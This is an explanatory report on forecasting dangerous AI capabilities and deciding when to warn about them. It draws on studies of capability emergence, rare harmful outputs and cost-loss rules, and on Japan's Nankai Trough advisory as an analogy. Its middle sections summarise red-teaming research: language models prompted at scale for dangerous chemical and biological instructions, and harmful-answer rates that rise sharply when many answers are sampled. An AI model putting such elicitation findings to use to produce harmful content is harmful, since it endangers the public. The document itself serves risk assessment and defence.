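Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for such a sign during training. The capability was induction, in which a model detects that a sequence of text is repeating, finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next. Researchers already knew that a simpler component, an attention head that looks back at the previous token, tends to form first. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) on an invented language. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and induction appeared between steps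 5,650 and 7,400.

The precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the run. The runs developed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability. Training loss, the usual measure of a model's prediction errors, predicted this order equally well, but it changed a median of only 50 steps before induction appeared, when the ability was already emerging.

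Howe used 15 of the runs to set forecast intervals 300 steps wide and checked them on the other 15, where they contained the true time in every run. By the same calculation as for a series of failed attempts, the true coverage could still be as low as 82%. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new runs. The intervals contained the true time in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different invented language.

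The rule failed in a third language, which Howe designed to defeat it. In that language, looking at the previous token helped with ordinary next-token prediction, so the precursor formed whether or not induction could follow. The simple rule gave ten false alarms on ten runs that could not develop induction. Howe repaired it by also requiring an early change in the model's behaviour at the same time as the precursor. The repaired rule gave no false alarms on those ten runs, though a rule with a 26% false-alarm rate would produce that result one time in 20. On runs that did develop induction, the repaired rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

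The 975-step lead also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, made the lead about 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. In 80 runs, the warning sign came at a median of 84% of the way to the ability, and intervals based on that proportion covered all five runs in a further blind test.

This is a single-author preprint about small models and one capability, and researchers had already identified that capability's precursor. Developers usually train a large model once, so they don't have 30 similar runs for calibration or any comparison runs in which the capability can't form. The experiments also concern training, so developers can't use them to estimate when a harness will become available for a finished model.

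The false alarms matter more for warnings than the successes do. All three small models in Qu's experiment mastered the parts of their task, but only one went on to combine them. Success on the separate parts of the break-in, an obvious precursor for Model M, could likewise be a false alarm. Before relying on such a sign, an issuer should check how often it appears in models that never gain the full ability.

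### Behaviour that appears only with heavy use

For a model already in service, a large number of requests may be enough to unlock a latent capability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. A test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly find none.

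Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare behaviour from a small test. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. This probability is tiny for most requests, and much of the risk comes from the few requests where it is largest.

Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that under certain conditions these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted this line and extended it to a much larger number of requests.

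As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in a million tries, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The power of ten has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the most effective of 100,000 would work about 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have produced no successes.

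The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been far off. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety forecast, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

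Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective request would work more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of whole answers they need to sample. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The resulting estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

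Angell and colleagues also show that checking a single answer per request can miss much of the risk. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. When it gave its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27%. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast for one wording is of little use for predicting another. However, they could predict average and worst-case risk on unseen requests from a set of measured ones.

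A developer who knows how often the model receives relevant requests can convert a forecast in numbers of requests into a time window. If a behaviour should appear within 100,000 relevant requests and the model receives 10,000 of them a week, the window is about ten weeks.

Jones and colleagues assumed that future requests resemble those in the test, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. They checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of requests they had tested. The method also covers only behaviour that the present model can produce, so it would not have accounted for a better harness for Model M.

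### How late testing distorts the estimate

Forecasters base their estimates of r and q on past test results, which may be out of date. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the consequences mathematically. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per level, and AI systems have moved d levels past a threshold, the chance that nobody has noticed is exp(−kd). This has the same form as the chance that an event does not happen within a given time, with levels of danger in place of years. The estimated danger level settles about 1/k levels below the true one, so doubling the detection rate halves the error.

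In one simulation by Bova and colleagues, the threshold was level 5 and AI systems gained one level per time step. Good tests detected the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate took an average of 1.5 steps and missed the crossing in just under 10% of cases. The researchers then assumed there were no good tests for dangers above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rose to about 10% for the better tests and 40% for the weaker ones. When the threshold itself was in the range without good tests, the chance exceeded 80% for both.

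Delay makes this worse because evaluators who start late have less time to build tests and a shorter record for judging the trend. If they underestimate today's danger, they may also design the next tests for too low a level of danger. Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, they assume that danger lies on a single scale and that tests never give false alarms.

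Model M's 9% forecast for six months assumes that no suitable harness exists when the six months begin. If the testers last checked three months before that, the forecast has to cover nine months, and the probability that the capability appears by the end is about 13%. Almost 5 points of that is the chance that it appeared before the six months began.

### How expert forecasts of AI capability have fared

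When there are few past cases to count, issuers of warnings turn to expert judgement. The largest public record of such judgements comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people who have proven accurate at forecasting).

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

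Forecasts from the newer panel have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

That result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three. With so few problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's score is roughly 15% to 58%, which barely excludes the experts' 14%.

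The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of a broader measurement, the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The survey ran in April and May 2026, and the best at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Almost all the progress that the panel expected by the end of December had happened by early May.

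Individual forecasters can err in the other direction. In December 2024, a forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions for the end of 2025, and later found they were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

The panel's errors are a reason for also calculating a forecast with a higher rate. If Model M's testers doubled r from 0.5 to 1, the six-month probability would rise from 9% to 16%. The errors are weaker evidence about how much to adjust the rate, because the questions are few and the surprises probably share a cause. The questions also concern the best benchmark score that any model achieves, while the arrival of one particular harness and its success on real networks may follow a different pattern.

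According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether an event will happen by a given date. Whether a harness will arrive is an ordinary question if the issuer defines it precisely. But estimating q means answering a conditional question, whether the break-in would work if the harness arrived. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. For now, an issuer has better grounds for using an AI forecaster to estimate r than to estimate q.

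### One number, a range or several scenarios

A single number is defensible when the forecaster has many comparable events to count and conditions are stable, as can be the case for harmful answers per million requests. For Model M's harness, the testers have only two past events and a judgement about real networks, so a single number isn't defensible.

A range works well when people agree on how the capability would appear but disagree about the values. Suppose the testers think r lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and q between 0.2 and 0.6. Combining the two low values gives a 2% chance within six months, and the two high values give 18%. If errors in r and q are unrelated, both are unlikely to be extreme at once, so this range is wider than the input ranges justify. A common remedy is to draw many random pairs of values and report the range that contains, say, the middle 80% of the results.

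The range should include both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. An issuer who asks ten experts for their best guesses and reports only the spread therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

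Past accuracy doesn't always show which forecasters to believe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while domain experts gave 9%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups had been about equally accurate on the questions already resolved, so reporting both figures is more honest than choosing one or publishing an average that neither group holds.

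Scenarios are better when the probability depends on an event people will be able to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, asks for the chance of various harms under separate assumptions about the pace of AI progress. For Model M, the main unknown might be whether a large company releases a powerful harness that anyone can copy. The figures below keep q at 0.4.

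| Scenario | Weight | Rate per year | Within 6 months | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep their best harnesses private | 30% | 0.1 | 2% | 10% |
| Public harnesses improve as before | 50% | 0.5 | 9% | 31% |
| A company releases a powerful harness | 20% | 2 | 25% | 40% |

The forecaster has to average the probabilities, which gives 10% for six months and 27% for three years. Averaging the rates first gives 0.68 a year and a three-year probability of 35%. That is too high because a fast rate adds little once the probability is close to q.

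The average is useful to a defender who has to act before knowing which scenario will occur. The separate rows are more useful to a defender who can wait, because if a company releases a powerful harness next month, the defender can raise the six-month estimate from 10% to 25% without a new forecast.

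## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a warning

Model M's testers estimate about a 9% chance that its break-in capability will appear within six months. Whether that is high enough for a warning depends on what precautions network defenders could take, what those would cost and how much damage they would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the event happened. Someone who takes it pays C either way. Someone who doesn't take it suffers the loss with probability p, which averages out at pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when

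p > C/L.

At a probability of 9%, a precaution passes this test if it costs less than 9% of the loss it prevents. For a company that would lose $1 million in the break-in, preventing it saves $90,000 on average. Repairing the weaknesses that Model M exploited costs $50,000, so it passes. Disconnecting remote access for six months would save the same amount but costs $200,000, so it fails.

L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be less than the total damage. If the repairs had only a 50% chance of stopping the break-in, their average saving would fall to $45,000, less than they cost. They might still be worthwhile because they also keep out ordinary intruders. If the repairs take two months, they protect the company for only the remaining four, and the chance that the capability appears in that time is just under 6%.

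The invented figures below apply the rule to four precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss it prevents | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close unused administrator accounts | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% |
| Repair the weaknesses Model M exploited | $50,000 | $1 million | 5% |
| Pay for night-time monitoring | $120,000 | $800,000 | 15% |
| Disconnect remote access for six months | $200,000 | $1 million | 20% |

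At 9%, the company should close the accounts and make the repairs. If a large company released a powerful harness, the six-month forecast would rise to 25% and all four precautions would be worth taking. Because the same probability can justify cheap steps but not expensive ones, a warning should list possible actions and give the probability or event that would make each worthwhile. Recipients can then plan the expensive steps without paying for them yet.

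Each threshold in the table applies only if the company takes no other precautions. If the repairs reduced the loss that disconnection could prevent to $400,000, the threshold for disconnecting would rise from 20% to 50%.

Recipients of the same forecast should act differently if their potential losses differ. In *Can Decision Theory Help End-Users Take the Appropriate Action in an Emergency?*, Harvey, Western and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to airlines, using the 2019 eruption of Raikoke, a volcano in Russia. They ran 1,000 simulations of the ash cloud and classified the ash in each place into one of four levels. An airline could fly as usual, carry extra fuel and check the engines afterwards, reroute the flight, or cancel it. For each action, they multiplied the loss at each ash level by the probability of that level and added up the results. They then chose the action with the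 smallest total.

They repeated this with different invented losses. In one version, every wrong decision carried the same loss, so the best action was the one that matched the most likely ash level. In another, flying as usual into heavy ash carried ten times the loss of cancelling a flight when there was almost no ash. If those were the only two ash levels and the only two actions, an airline should cancel once the chance of heavy ash passed 1 in 2 with equal losses, or 1 in 11 with the second set. Harvey and colleagues found that changing the losses could significantly change which regions, and so which flight paths, counted as hazardous.

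An issuer must also consider recipients who overreact. At 9%, each company that makes the repairs gains $40,000 on average, and each one that disconnects remote access loses $110,000. The warning would do more harm than good if more than four companies disconnected for every eleven that made repairs. It would also do no good if every company that should make the repairs would have made them without it.

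### When the multiplication fails

Often nobody knows how large the loss would be, but a defender can use the rule to calculate how large it would have to be to justify the precaution. At a 9% probability, a $50,000 precaution is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of more than about $556,000. Deciding whether a break-in would cost more than that is easier than estimating what it would cost.

This rule doesn't help if the loss has no clear upper limit. If a capability might help someone kill millions of people, almost any probability multiplied by that loss exceeds the cost of almost any precaution. Following the rule would mean taking every precaution against every claimed capability of this kind, with no way to tell which matters most. The result also depends on very small probabilities, which forecasters have the least evidence to estimate. Even when the loss is limited, an average can mislead.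 A company that one break-in would bankrupt may sensibly spend more than its average loss on precautions, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to lose.

The rule also adds up costs and losses as if one person bore them all. A developer that restricts Model M gives up revenue, while the benefit goes to hospitals and companies whose networks stay safe. The restriction may be worthwhile overall even though the developer would reject it if it considered only its own finances. An official who would be blamed for a missed disaster but doesn't pay for cancelled business has the opposite incentive, to warn too often.

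Finally, the probability estimate may be too poorly supported to use in this calculation. The plausible range for Model M ran from 2% to 18%. Across that whole range, closing the accounts is worthwhile and disconnecting remote access isn't, so the uncertainty doesn't affect either decision. The repairs, however, are worthwhile at 18% but not at 2%. The rule needs only the average probability, but the testers have little evidence for theirs. A company can instead compare the two possible mistakes. If the true probability is 2%, making the repairs costs $30,000 more than it saves on average. If it is 18%, skipping them costs $130,000 more on average than making them. The second mistake is larger, which favours making the repairs.

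### Japan's Nankai Trough advisory

Japan has a working system for warning about a known hazard whose timing is unknown. The Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, is the boundary where the Philippine Sea plate slides under Japan. According to *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?* (Toda, Stein and Sevilgen, 2024), earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 have struck there every 100 to 200 years. The last two came in 1944 and 1946. Toda and colleagues estimate that some coastal towns might have only about five minutes' warning of a tsunami. ThePrint reported that such a disaster could kill hundreds of thousands of people and cause a trillion dollars of damage.

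The Japanese government accepts that nobody can predict when a great earthquake will strike. Its warning system relies instead on the observation that one sometimes follows a smaller earthquake nearby. In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that devastated the region.

Since 2019, the Japan Meteorological Agency has applied fixed criteria, summarised in its leaflet *Nankai Trough Earthquake* (2025). When an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more strikes in or near the zone where a great earthquake could start, the agency announces an analysis and calls a panel of experts. Unusual slow slipping of the plates, which residents can't feel, also starts an analysis. The agency then issues an alert, an advisory, or a notice that neither applies. The probabilities below come from the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Review and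 Improvement of Responses to the Nankai Trough Advisory* (2024).

| Level | Trigger | Official advice | Chance of a great earthquake within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Keep up ordinary preparations | About 0.1% |
| Advisory | Magnitude 7.0 or more in or near the zone, or unusual slow slip | For a week, carry on with daily life, recheck preparations and be ready to flee | About 0.4% after an earthquake (6 of 1,437 past cases) |
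| Alert | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | For a week, leave places that a tsunami would reach too quickly; then follow the advisory for another week | About 7% (7 of 103 past cases) |

The normal figure comes from an official estimate of a 70% to 80% chance within 30 years. Assuming a constant rate, as for Model M's harness, a 75% chance over 30 years implies a rate of −ln(0.25)/30, or 0.046 a year, about 0.09% a week. In September 2025, a government panel changed the 30-year estimate to between 60% and 90% or higher. Officials said the change reflected a new calculation method and didn't mean the risk had risen, according to The Nation's *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025). The weekly figure still rounds to about 0.1%.

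The advisory's 0.4% comes from earthquakes worldwide. With only six cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.9%. The figure also depends on what counts as "nearby". The Meteorological Agency's announcement of the first advisory (2024) counted great earthquakes within 50 kilometres of the first one. A newer Cabinet Office leaflet, *What Is Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information?*, counts those within 500 kilometres and uses an updated catalogue. It finds 19 cases in 1,529, or about 1%, and notes that nobody has confirmed such a sequence on the Nankai Trough. A change of definition and data can therefore triple the official probability, even with more than a century of records.

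For slow slip, the Cabinet Office says only that the chance of an earthquake is higher than usual, because no method exists to quantify it. The agency would still issue an advisory, so Japan is prepared to warn on evidence it can't turn into a probability, as long as following the advice causes little disruption.

The levels fit the cost-loss rule. In a normal week, a temporary precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than a thousandth of the loss it prevents. During an advisory the limit rises to about four thousandths, which may justify sleeping in a safer room with a packed bag. Moving out for a week costs far more, and the official advice reserves that for an alert, when the chance is 7%. Securing furniture is worth doing with or without an advisory because the benefit lasts for decades, so an advisory can only remind people to do it.

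The one-week limit is a matter of policy. Toda and colleagues point out that the earthquake risk declines gradually, with no sudden change on the eighth day. Still, the records make a week a reasonable choice. Of the 1,437 earthquakes in the older count, two (about 0.14%) were followed by a great earthquake in the second week, which is close to the normal weekly figure.

### The first advisory, August 2024

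At 16:42 on 8 August 2024, an earthquake struck off Miyazaki, on the southern island of Kyushu. The agency announced an analysis at 17:00, the panel met at 17:30, and the agency issued the first advisory in the system's history at 19:15. The minister for disaster management addressed the public at 20:00. Kochi Prefecture (2026), on the threatened coast, reports that its disaster headquarters also met at 20:00.

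The panel put the moment magnitude, the measure used in the criteria, at 7.0, exactly the minimum for an advisory. In the advisory, the agency described the chance of a great earthquake as relatively higher than normal and gave the count of 6 in 1,437. It added that it was not announcing that one would certainly happen within any particular period. The government asked people to continue their social and economic activities while rechecking their preparations.

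No great earthquake followed, and the government ended its call for special caution at 17:00 on 15 August. At a probability of 0.4%, about 239 out of 240 advisories would end this way, so one quiet week is almost no evidence that the agency was wrong to issue this one. Repeated advisories with no great earthquake could still reduce public trust in the system.

When the Nankai Trough advisory ended, the governor of Ehime Prefecture wrote in *Requests Following the End of the Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory* (Nakamura, 2024) that "this does not mean the threat of a major earthquake has disappeared". He asked residents to keep preparing and not to hoard food. A week later, the Meteorological Agency's eighth commentary on the Nankai Trough (2024) reported no notable change in how firmly the plates were locked. It also warned that some great earthquakes had struck more than a week after a first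 earthquake, and that the next great earthquake could come without any preceding sign.

Toda and colleagues questioned whether this earthquake deserved an advisory. Similar ones had struck roughly the same place in 1931, 1961 and 1996, and no great earthquake had followed. They calculated that the 2024 earthquake had raised the stress on the part of the fault that broke in 1946 by only 0.01 bar, about a tenth of the increase that typically brings more earthquakes. They would have supported an advisory or even an alert if the 2024 earthquake had struck within the area that broke in 1944 and 1946. Japan's fixed criteria leave out this kind of evidence because they treat every magnitude 7 earthquake in the zone alike, but they allow a decision within three hours, before seismologists have settled such arguments.

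### What people did with it

In surveys, between a fifth and a quarter of the people who had heard of the advisory said they did nothing. Ohtani and Hayashi's *Effects of the August 2024 Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* is based on a survey of 3,200 people in eight prefectures, and its results cover the 2,800 outside Tokyo. Yasumoto's *Residents' Responses to the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* reports two nationwide University of Tokyo surveys, the first with 9,400 respondents and the second with preliminary results. The table gives Yasumoto's figures for people in the areas designated for earthquake preparation.

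| | Yasumoto, first survey | Ohtani and Hayashi | Yasumoto, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | 9–11 August | 20–22 August | From 14 November |
| People in these results | 3,665 | 2,800 | 3,363 |
| Did nothing | 20.2% | 24.7% | 20.4% |
| Checked emergency supplies at home | 21.3% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| Checked that furniture was secure | 8.6% | 5.5% | 13.4% |

The most common response was to look for more information. In Ohtani and Hayashi's survey, 47% turned to television and 37% to the internet. Only 5.2% slept in a safer part of the house, though that was on the official list and takes almost no effort. The surveys worded the furniture item differently, and respondents to Yasumoto's second survey were recalling what they had done three months earlier, so small differences between the columns mean little.

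The advisory prompted few unprepared people to start preparing. Of 3,852 people in Yasumoto's second survey who had not secured their furniture, 2.4% did so after the advisory. Ohtani and Hayashi, who had run a similar survey in July 2023, found larger changes in supplies. The share of people storing drinking water rose from 52.7% to 64.6%, and the share storing emergency food from 42.0% to 52.1%. Some of the increase may be due to the destructive earthquake that struck the Noto Peninsula in January 2024. Ohtani and Hayashi concluded that the advisory had little effect on preparedness.

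In the designated areas, about three-quarters of the 98 respondents who had planned to go to the sea changed or cancelled their plans, as did more than a third of the 298 who had planned to travel. Few people had such plans, so those who changed or cancelled them were a small share of the population. But when Yasumoto asked all respondents what they would do next time if they had a trip planned, about half said they would change or cancel it. Only 22% of those who knew of the advisory clearly remembered hearing that going to the beach was fine.

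Some people may have cancelled because they believed an earthquake was coming. During the advisory, 33% of people in the designated areas who had heard of it expected a large earthquake where they lived, and another 44% expected a smaller one. In November, only 19% said they had taken the advisory for a prediction. Ohtani and Hayashi found a similar drop. In 2023, more than 60% thought an advisory would mean at least an even chance of a great earthquake within a week, compared with about 30% after the quiet week in 2024. They suspect that people who knew nothing had happened misremembered what they had expected. Surveys taken during a warning are therefore better evidence of how people understood it than surveys taken afterwards.

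The end of the advisory caused less confusion. In Yasumoto's second survey, 41% of people in the designated areas who had heard that it had ended felt relieved, and 29% wondered whether it was really safe to relax. Only 4% thought they no longer needed to prepare.

### Firms and local governments

The Cabinet Office also published *Survey Results on Responses to the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* (2024), which covers replies from 69 designated public corporations, such as utilities and transport operators, and 337 other firms, nearly all in transport and tourism. The most common steps among the 337 firms required few resources.

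| Step | Firms, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed how to reach staff | 177 |
| Checked emergency supplies | 150 |
| Reviewed how to guide customers to safety | 140 |
| Inspected facilities | 132 |
| Slowed or suspended trains or other transport | 22 |
| Restricted or closed facilities | 19 |
| Cancelled or postponed events | 13 |

One railway's response was particularly well matched to the risk. It limited its trains to the highest speed at which they could still stop between the earthquake early-warning signal and the arrival of the strongest shaking. This kept the service running with modest disruption. A mobile phone company postponed work at height, and some retailers rationed bottled water to keep supplies steady.

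Tourism businesses had less control over their costs. Guests cancelled, some hotels waived their cancellation fees, and one tour company with no plan for an advisory could only tell customers to continue their trips. Hotels lost income because of a warning meant to protect lives across the whole region. According to the minutes of the government's Nankai Trough working group (2024), experts who met in September 2024 raised a similar problem about the cost of shelters that municipalities had opened, and suggested that disaster-relief law might cover it.

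Firms that worked across municipal borders also had to deal with local governments that read the same advisory differently. All 29 prefectures and 571 of the 707 municipalities in the designated areas replied to a Cabinet Office survey. Jiji Press (2024) reported that only 21.5% of the municipalities said they had known the system well enough to respond promptly, and 12.8% said they hadn't known how it worked or what to do. Among the municipalities that replied, 398 set up a disaster headquarters or something similar, 30 opened shelters, and five issued evacuation notices.

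Decisions about events varied just as much. Some places postponed their fireworks, while others went ahead after planning how to get the crowd to high ground. One city cancelled its next events but kept the fireworks on 10 August, the biggest gathering of the season. Local differences can be sensible, because a tsunami would reach some towns in minutes and others much later or not at all. But Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025) reports that the existing guidelines focused on the higher-level alert and contained little about an advisory. Local governments had to improvise. Some told the Cabinet Office that their response had been excessive, while others urged the office not to be afraid of false alarms.

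One municipality used the attention to help residents plan their evacuations. In the weeks after the advisory, its staff visited about 2,400 residents to discuss when, where and with whom they would evacuate. About 1,300 of them completed a personal evacuation plan.

In December 2024, the Cabinet Office announced improvements: it would hold joint press conferences with the Meteorological Agency and explain more clearly how an advisory period differs from normal times. It published a collection of local responses in June 2025 and revised guidelines that August, according to its *Review and Improvement after the First Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* (2026). The government had planned a new section for local governments and lists of what each group should do under an advisory. The collection, *Casebook of Responses* (2025), cautions against copying its examples uniformly because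 they include decisions that suited particular places and industries.

### The advisory for Hokkaido and Sanriku

Japan has a second system for the northern coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku. In *Residents' Reactions to the August 2024 Advisory* (2026), Yasumoto traces both systems to the events of 2011. Both call for precautions after an earthquake of about magnitude 7, because one of magnitude 8 or more may follow within days. The northern advisory corresponds to the lower of the two Nankai levels. It also has a local precedent, because the 2011 sequence took place off Sanriku, while the Nankai Trough has no confirmed case of a magnitude 7 earthquake leading to one of magnitude 8 or more.

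The agency first issued the northern advisory on 9 December 2025, sixteen months after the first Nankai advisory. The Cabinet Office had already decided to apply the lessons of August 2024 to both systems. Early in 2026, Suzuki, Mizui and colleagues asked 65 companies and organisations whether they had known about the northern advisory beforehand and whether their responses had gone smoothly. The conference abstract for their study, *Survey and Analysis of Corporate and Organizational Responses*, lists the questions but not the answers.

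### Where the comparison with AI fails

Japanese officials can count what happened after more than 1,400 earthquakes, but no comparable catalogue exists of AI models that gained a dangerous ability after release. An AI developer therefore can't look up the equivalent of 6 in 1,437. Model M's testers had only two past harness improvements to count, neither of which involved Model M. Even the Japanese figure tripled when officials changed the definition and the data, and a figure based on two events is far more sensitive to such changes.

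Japan also has a fixed trigger. Instruments measure the magnitude, a map shows whether the earthquake was in the zone, and the criteria determine the level. An issuer of AI warnings could copy part of this by choosing a trigger in advance. For Model M, it could be the publication of a harness that completes at least 97% of the steps in an agreed test. That would speed up the decision and make it harder for a developer with a product to sell to talk the issuer out of a warning. But the issuer would have to use judgement to set the threshold, and a harness that criminals kept secret wouldn't trigger a warning, whereas a magnitude 7 earthquake can't be hidden.

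The most important difference is that a warning about Model M could change the probability of the event it warns about. Criminals might learn from it that the missing harness is worth building, and defenders might close the weaknesses that the harness would exploit. The precautions people took in Japan during that week in August could change only the damage from a great earthquake, not the chance of one.

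If the warning doubled the rate at which suitable harnesses arrive, that by itself would raise the six-month probability to 16%. If defenders' repairs also halved the chance that the break-in works on real networks, from 0.4 to 0.2, the probability would be 8%, slightly lower than without the warning. If the repairs reduced that chance only to 0.3, the probability would be 12%, so the warning would have made the break-in more likely.

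The issuer of an AI warning has to compare the probability of harm without the warning, p₀, with the probability of harm with it, p₁. The warning is worthwhile when p₀ times the loss without it exceeds p₁ times the loss with it plus the cost of everyone's response. The warning's wording and audience affect p₁, because network defenders need a list of weaknesses to repair, while a public description of the missing harness would mostly help people trying to build it.

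## Choosing a warning level when a capability cannot be ruled out

Warnings usually carry a level such as "High" or "Critical", and many recipients will remember little else. AI developers now often choose the level before they know whether the model has the capability. For example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. How much a network defender can learn from this depends on what a level is supposed to mean.

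### Three meanings on one scale

A level can describe the present state, forecast what may happen next, or tell people what to do. Volcano observatories have tried all three.

New Zealand's volcanic alert scale mainly describes a volcano's current activity. Levels 1 and 2 are for unrest, and levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions. On 18 November 2019, scientists raised the island volcano Whakaari from level 1 to level 2, the highest level for a volcano that isn't erupting. Tours continued, and on 9 December it erupted with 47 people on the island, 22 of whom died. Level 2 described the volcano accurately, but it didn't include the probability of an eruption during a two-hour visit or an instruction for tour companies to stay away.

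Japan's volcanic alert scale ties each level to an action, from staying away from the crater up to evacuating. In September 2014, the Japan Meteorological Agency recorded a burst of small earthquakes under Mount Ontake and told local officials about them, but kept the volcano at level 1, then labeled "normal". Hikers were near the summit when it erupted on 27 September, and 63 people died or went missing. The agency later replaced the label with a reminder that the volcano is active.

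In the United States, the volcano alert level "Watch" covers both a restless volcano that is more likely than usual to erupt and one that is already erupting with limited hazards, so someone who hears only the word can't tell whether the volcano is already erupting. The system has a separate colour code for aviation, because lava that threatens houses may not endanger aircraft.

Tying a warning level to an action also affects how officials choose the level. If raising it automatically closes a volcano to visitors in the tourist season, officials have a reason to wait for more evidence, and the level then reflects the volcano's condition less accurately.

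AI developers' levels have the same problem. "High" describes what a model can do, but it also requires the developer to have certain safeguards. When a developer treats a model as High without proof, it is only committing itself to those safeguards, but outsiders may think it has found that the model is that capable.

### Where developers draw the lines

A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for each kind of risk. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical one opens a route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

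In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of practically important flaws. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

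A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and pointed out that a model could greatly help human attackers before automating anything. It called the Critical threshold extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the definition of Critical, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed that threshold.

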